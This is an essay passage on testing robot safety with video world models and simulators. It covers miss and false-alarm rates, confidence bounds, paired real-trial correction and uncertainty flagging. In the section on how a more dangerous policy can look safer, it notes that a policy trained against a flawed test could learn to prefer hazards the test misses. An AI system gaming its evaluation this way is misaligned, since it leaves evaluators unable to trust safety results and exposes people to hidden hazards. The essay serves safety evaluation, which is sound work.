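The traditional drawback of a simulator is the work of building each scene, but AI has made that work easier. In one of Rao's examples, Gemini 4 Argon built a model of a pedal bin in the simulator MuJoCo. A four-legged robot practiced in the simulation before it stepped on the real pedal and dropped a can into the bin. Argon can also build such models from camera footage or a paper sketch.

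Video models still cover a wider range of scenes than simulators. From a single image, they can produce smoke, cloth, spilled liquid and people, all of which are hard to simulate and to render realistically. A policy that works from camera images needs that realism. Simulators can also leave out facts, as video models do. If a simulated door has no lock, the simulator can't represent whether the door was left unlocked.

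The better choice depends on what determines the outcome of the test. Written rules work well for locks, inventories and turn order. They work poorly for a glass slipping from a gripper, because whoever writes the rule would have to decide in advance when the glass slips, which is what the test is meant to find out. A physics simulator can calculate when it slips if its values for friction and weight are right.

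The two approaches can also be combined. State World Models already guides its video with a rough 3D scene made of boxes. If a physics simulator replaced the boxes, it could determine what happens to the glass, and the video model would only have to draw it. A program would still have to check each frame against the simulator, in case the video showed the glass in the gripper after it had fallen in the simulator.

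## How an error of state changes the result of a safety test

If a robot drops a glass but the generated video still shows it in the gripper, the robot passes a test that it should have failed. Other errors of state make a robot fail when it did nothing dangerous. The table gives the usual effect of each kind of error.

| Error of state | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard vanishes | A hand disappears as the gripper closes on it | Missed hazard |
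| A hazard freezes | A pan left on a lit burner stays cold while out of view | Missed hazard |
| An object appears from nowhere | A knife appears in the robot's path | False alarm |
| A rule breaks | The gripper passes through a full glass without knocking it over | Missed hazard |
| A rule breaks | A locked cupboard of chemicals swings open | False alarm |

There are exceptions. An invented box, for example, could shield a hand that the real robot would have hit.

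### Two errors that cancel out

Let $p$ be the share of runs in which a policy would act unsafely in reality, $m$ the share of those runs that the test misses, and $f$ the share of safe runs in which it raises a false alarm. The measured unsafe rate is then

$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f.$$

Both $m$ and $f$ describe the whole test, because errors by either the world model or the judge can affect the result, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. If the video loses 30% of hazards and the judge misses 25% of the rest, $m$ is $1-0.7\times0.75=47.5\%$.

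The rates in this section's worked examples, including that one, are invented. Suppose $p$ is 2%, $m$ is 60% and $f$ is 1%. In 10,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really unsafe | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Really safe | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 178 | 9,822 | 10,000 |

The measured rate of 1.78% is close to the true 2%, but only 45% of the alarms are real. If the developer fixed all 80 unsafe behaviors that the test caught, every remaining alarm would be false, and the policy would still act unsafely in 120 runs.

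Li and colleagues compared their *DreamTrue* model with a conventional simulator on 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. The model's success rates differed from the simulator's by 7.08 percentage points on average, but the errors went in both directions, so the overall bias was only 0.42 points.

A tester who knows $m$ and $f$ can work back to the true rate:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{1-m-f}.$$

For rare hazards, the true rate inferred from a measured rate is very sensitive to $f$. If the measured rate is 1.78% and $m$ is 60%, the true rate would be 0.7% if $f$ were 1.5%, but 3.2% if $f$ were 0.5%.

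Xu and colleagues measured rates analogous to $m$ and $f$, but for failed tasks rather than hazards. After further training on its standard data, their model that predicts success as a number rated 80% of 484 real failures as likely successes, and 31% of 1,196 real successes as likely failures. At these rates, the measured failure rate falls as the real one rises, from 31% if every attempt succeeds to 20% if every attempt fails.

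Training on verified failures cut the share of failures missed to 30% but raised the false alarm rate to 38%. If a safety test had those error rates and the true unsafe rate were 2%, the measured unsafe rate would be 39%, and fewer than 4 in 100 alarms would be real.

### How the more dangerous policy can look safer

A simulator may reproduce some kinds of hazard well and others badly, so its value of $m$ depends on the kind of hazard. Here are two policies, assuming no false alarms.

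| Policy | Hazard | Really unsafe (%) | Missed (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Touches a hand in plain view | 4 | 10 | 3.6 |
| B | Leaves a burner on and moves away | 6 | 80 | 1.2 |

B is more dangerous than A, but the test makes it look three times as safe. A policy trained against such a test could learn to prefer hazards that the test misses.

*GigaWorld-1* says an evaluator should preserve the policies' ranking, success and risk profile, but its primary measure is the correlation between success rates. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure can miss differences in where policies fail. It tested five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in seven world models and a conventional simulator. The best world model's success rates correlated with the simulator's at 0.60, but the correlation for how often each policy failed at each stage of a task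 was only 0.05. Two runs of the simulator correlated with each other at 0.94 and 0.90 on the same measures, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

They also picked 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate in the simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points. The seven world models understated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four of the world models showed the success rate rising, one showed no change, and two showed a drop of only 20 points.

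The choice of pairs explains part of this result, because a model that placed the same sharp drop a few centimeters away would also have understated the drop. But a tester who used such a model to decide where a robot can work safely would still set the limit in the wrong place.

### What zero failures prove

Suppose 300 rollouts produce no alarm. As in the traffic-light example, the tester can then be 95% confident that the simulated rate is below about 1% ($0.99^{300}\approx0.05$). The limit on the real rate is higher:

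$$p \le \frac{q}{1-m}.$$

If the test misses 80% of hazards, the real rate could be as high as 5%. Lowering this upper limit to 1% would take about 1,500 clean rollouts. If the test misses every hazard of some kind, no number of clean rollouts can set an upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

The calculation assumes that the rollouts are independent, that their scenes are a random sample of those the robot will meet, and that $m$ is known for the hazards this policy would cause. A deliberate search for hazards, like the one in the Veo simulator, does not sample scenes at random. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), on software testing, points out that finding no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is below a required limit. It adds that a failure affecting one input in ten thousand may take many thousands of runs to appear once.

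*StressDream* (2026) steers a video model toward accidents described in text. This speeds up the search for hazards and can reveal some that ordinary rollouts would rarely show. But the share of steered videos that contain an accident is not an accident rate, and the steering may have caused some of the accidents.

The same limits apply to measurements of $m$. *MiraBench*, by Yang and colleagues, tests models on cases where the robot should fail. In a hand-labeled part of the test, DreamDojo wrongly showed a success in 60% of 30 clips, Happy Horse in 38% of 29, and Wan2.1-14B in none of 29. With so few clips, Wan's true rate could still be almost 10%.

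### Correcting the result with paired real trials

A tester can also run the real robot in some of the simulated scenes and use the differences to correct the rest. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method called SureSim. Let $Y_i$ be the real score in scene $i$ and $F_i$ the simulated score in the same scene. With $n$ paired scenes and $N$ further scenes that are only simulated, the simplest version of the estimate is

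$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}F_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-F_i).$$

Suppose the simulator shows unsafe behavior in 20% of 1,000 scenes. In 100 other scenes, the simulator shows 22 unsafe runs and the real robot has 30. The correction adds this difference of 8 percentage points to the 20%, so the estimate is 28%.

The method also gives a confidence interval, which is valid however bad the simulator is, because a poor simulator makes the interval wider. This holds only if all the scenes are independent draws from the range of scenes that the claim covers, the tester chooses the paired scenes at random, and the scores have fixed limits, such as 0 and 1.

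Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used a physics simulator and left video models to future work. For one policy, 60 paired trials and 700 extra simulated ones gave a 90% interval that was 0.16 wide on average, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. The method reduced the number of real trials needed to reach that width by over 25%. For a second policy, the reduction was over 20%. The extra simulated objects came from other collections, so the experiment only approximately met the condition that scenes come from a common range.

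The same pairing is possible with a video model. In *PiL-World* (2026), the real and generated runs start from the same camera image and instruction and use the same policy.

### Why the correction helps less with rare hazards

If $Y$ and $F$ are 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one, then $Y-F$ is 1 for a missed hazard, −1 for a false alarm and 0 when the two agree. Its variance is

$$pm+(1-p)f-\big(pm-(1-p)f\big)^2.$$

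In the first example, with $p$ at 2%, this variance is 0.0218. The variance of the real results alone is $p(1-p)=0.0196$, so adding the simulator would make the estimate less precise. For rare hazards, this correction helps only if more than about half of the alarms are real, and in this example only 45% are. Multiplying the simulated scores by a well-chosen weight would avoid this loss of precision, but even the best weight would reduce the variance by only 17%.

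Badithela and colleagues had this problem with a policy that performed almost perfectly in reality, with an average score of 0.983. The differences between real and simulated scores had a variance of 0.029, compared with 0.014 for the real scores, and simulation did not narrow the interval.

A small paired sample may also contain no missed hazards. At the rates in the example, 60 paired trials have a 48% chance of including none ($0.988^{60}\approx0.48$). It is more efficient to stage each hazard with harmless props and see whether the simulator reproduces it. This measures $m$, but not how often the hazard would arise in normal use.

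Testers can also repeat some of the passed tests in a more accurate simulator. *SimFusion* (2026) includes such a check in its tests of automated driving systems. The less accurate simulator ran the most tests but found the fewest failures. A method that chose between the two simulators for each test found up to 2.1 times as many failures as the more accurate one alone.

### Can a video model flag its own errors?

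If testers could tell when a model's video is unreliable, they would know which runs to repeat on a real robot. The simplest sign is disagreement between repeated generations. In *How Confident are Video Models?*, Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025) use a language model to write ten more detailed versions of a prompt, then generate ten videos from each version. They measure the vagueness of the original prompt by the variety among the detailed versions, and the video model's uncertainty by the variety among videos generated from the same version.

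More uncertain videos tended to be less accurate. The relationship was statistically significant at the 99% level on one dataset but only at 89.9% on the other, below the usual 95% standard. The method needs 100 videos per prompt and doesn't show which part of a video is doubtful.

*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, C³, that gets a more detailed signal from a single generation. C³ trains a probe on the video model's activations to estimate, for each small part of the compressed video, the probability $\hat q$ that its error is below a chosen threshold. The training penalty is $(\hat q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the part was accurate and 0 if not. This penalty is lowest on average when $\hat q$ equals the true probability that the part is accurate.

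The usual measure of such probabilities is calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across all confidence levels. If 75% of the parts given 80% confidence are accurate, the gap at that level is 0.05. C³'s calibration error was 0.073 on DROID, a large set of robot recordings, and about 0.10 in 50 runs with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting or objects. In the examples shown, C³ marked both a carrot that appeared from nowhere and areas hidden behind the robot's arm as uncertain.

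A confidence signal can have a low calibration error and still fail to show where the errors are. A model that gave every part the average accuracy as its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't show which parts were wrong. The correlation between confidence and error is a better measure of this, and it was weak (−0.13 to −0.37). The calibration guarantee also holds only for scenes like the training data, and with a short history the model may not retain which areas were uncertain.

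I expect vanished hazards to be especially hard to flag. If a hand disappears, the model only has to draw a patch of empty table, which is easy and may get high confidence. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) warns more generally that generative models can be confident far from their training data, so methods that rely on a model's uncertainty assume that this uncertainty is high where the model is wrong.

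*HaWMPO* (2026) instead relies on a separate network, which learns to spot errors by comparing generated video with recordings of the same robot actions, including failed attempts. The network then scores each new eight-frame segment.

*SC3-Eval* (2026) ends a rollout early when uncertainty is high. In a safety test, the tester should report these runs separately, because they may be the dangerous ones. If 100 of 1,000 runs stop early and 9 of the rest raise an alarm, the alarm rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%, depending on how many of the stopped runs would have raised one.

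### A procedure for testers

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a robot can clear a kitchen table safely while a person sits at it.

1. **List the facts that the claim depends on.** For contact with the person, these include where the person's hands are and whether the gripper touches them. For a fire, they include whether a burner is on and how hot the pan has become. The definition of harm should be separate from task success, as it is in *EAST* (2026), a method for testing robots in conventional simulators. The robot that shut the laptop on the scissors had, after all, completed its task.
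2. **Test each fact in the simulator.** Stage the hazard with props, record the robot's movements, and have the video model generate the same run. Include safe versions to measure false alarms, use the same judge as in the real test, and keep hidden processes out of view for as long as the task would.
3. **Run the policy in a random sample of scenes.** *EAST* reports whether a hazard arose separately from whether the robot handled it safely. A run in which the robot never goes near a hand is weak evidence that it avoids hands.
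4. **Limit the claim to the facts that held.** Suppose the simulator reproduces all 30 staged contacts with a prop hand but leaves the pan cold in 18 of 20 burner tests, and 300 random rollouts then raise no alarm. For contact, $m$ is below about 10% with 95% confidence, so the real rate is below about 1.1%. Both limits hold together with at least 90% confidence, provided that the staged contacts resemble those the robot would really cause. For the burner, $m$ is around 90%, and the same 300 rollouts would allow a real rate of about 10%. The developer should leave fire out of the claim until a test on the real robot, or in a simulator that keeps track of the burner, can cover it.
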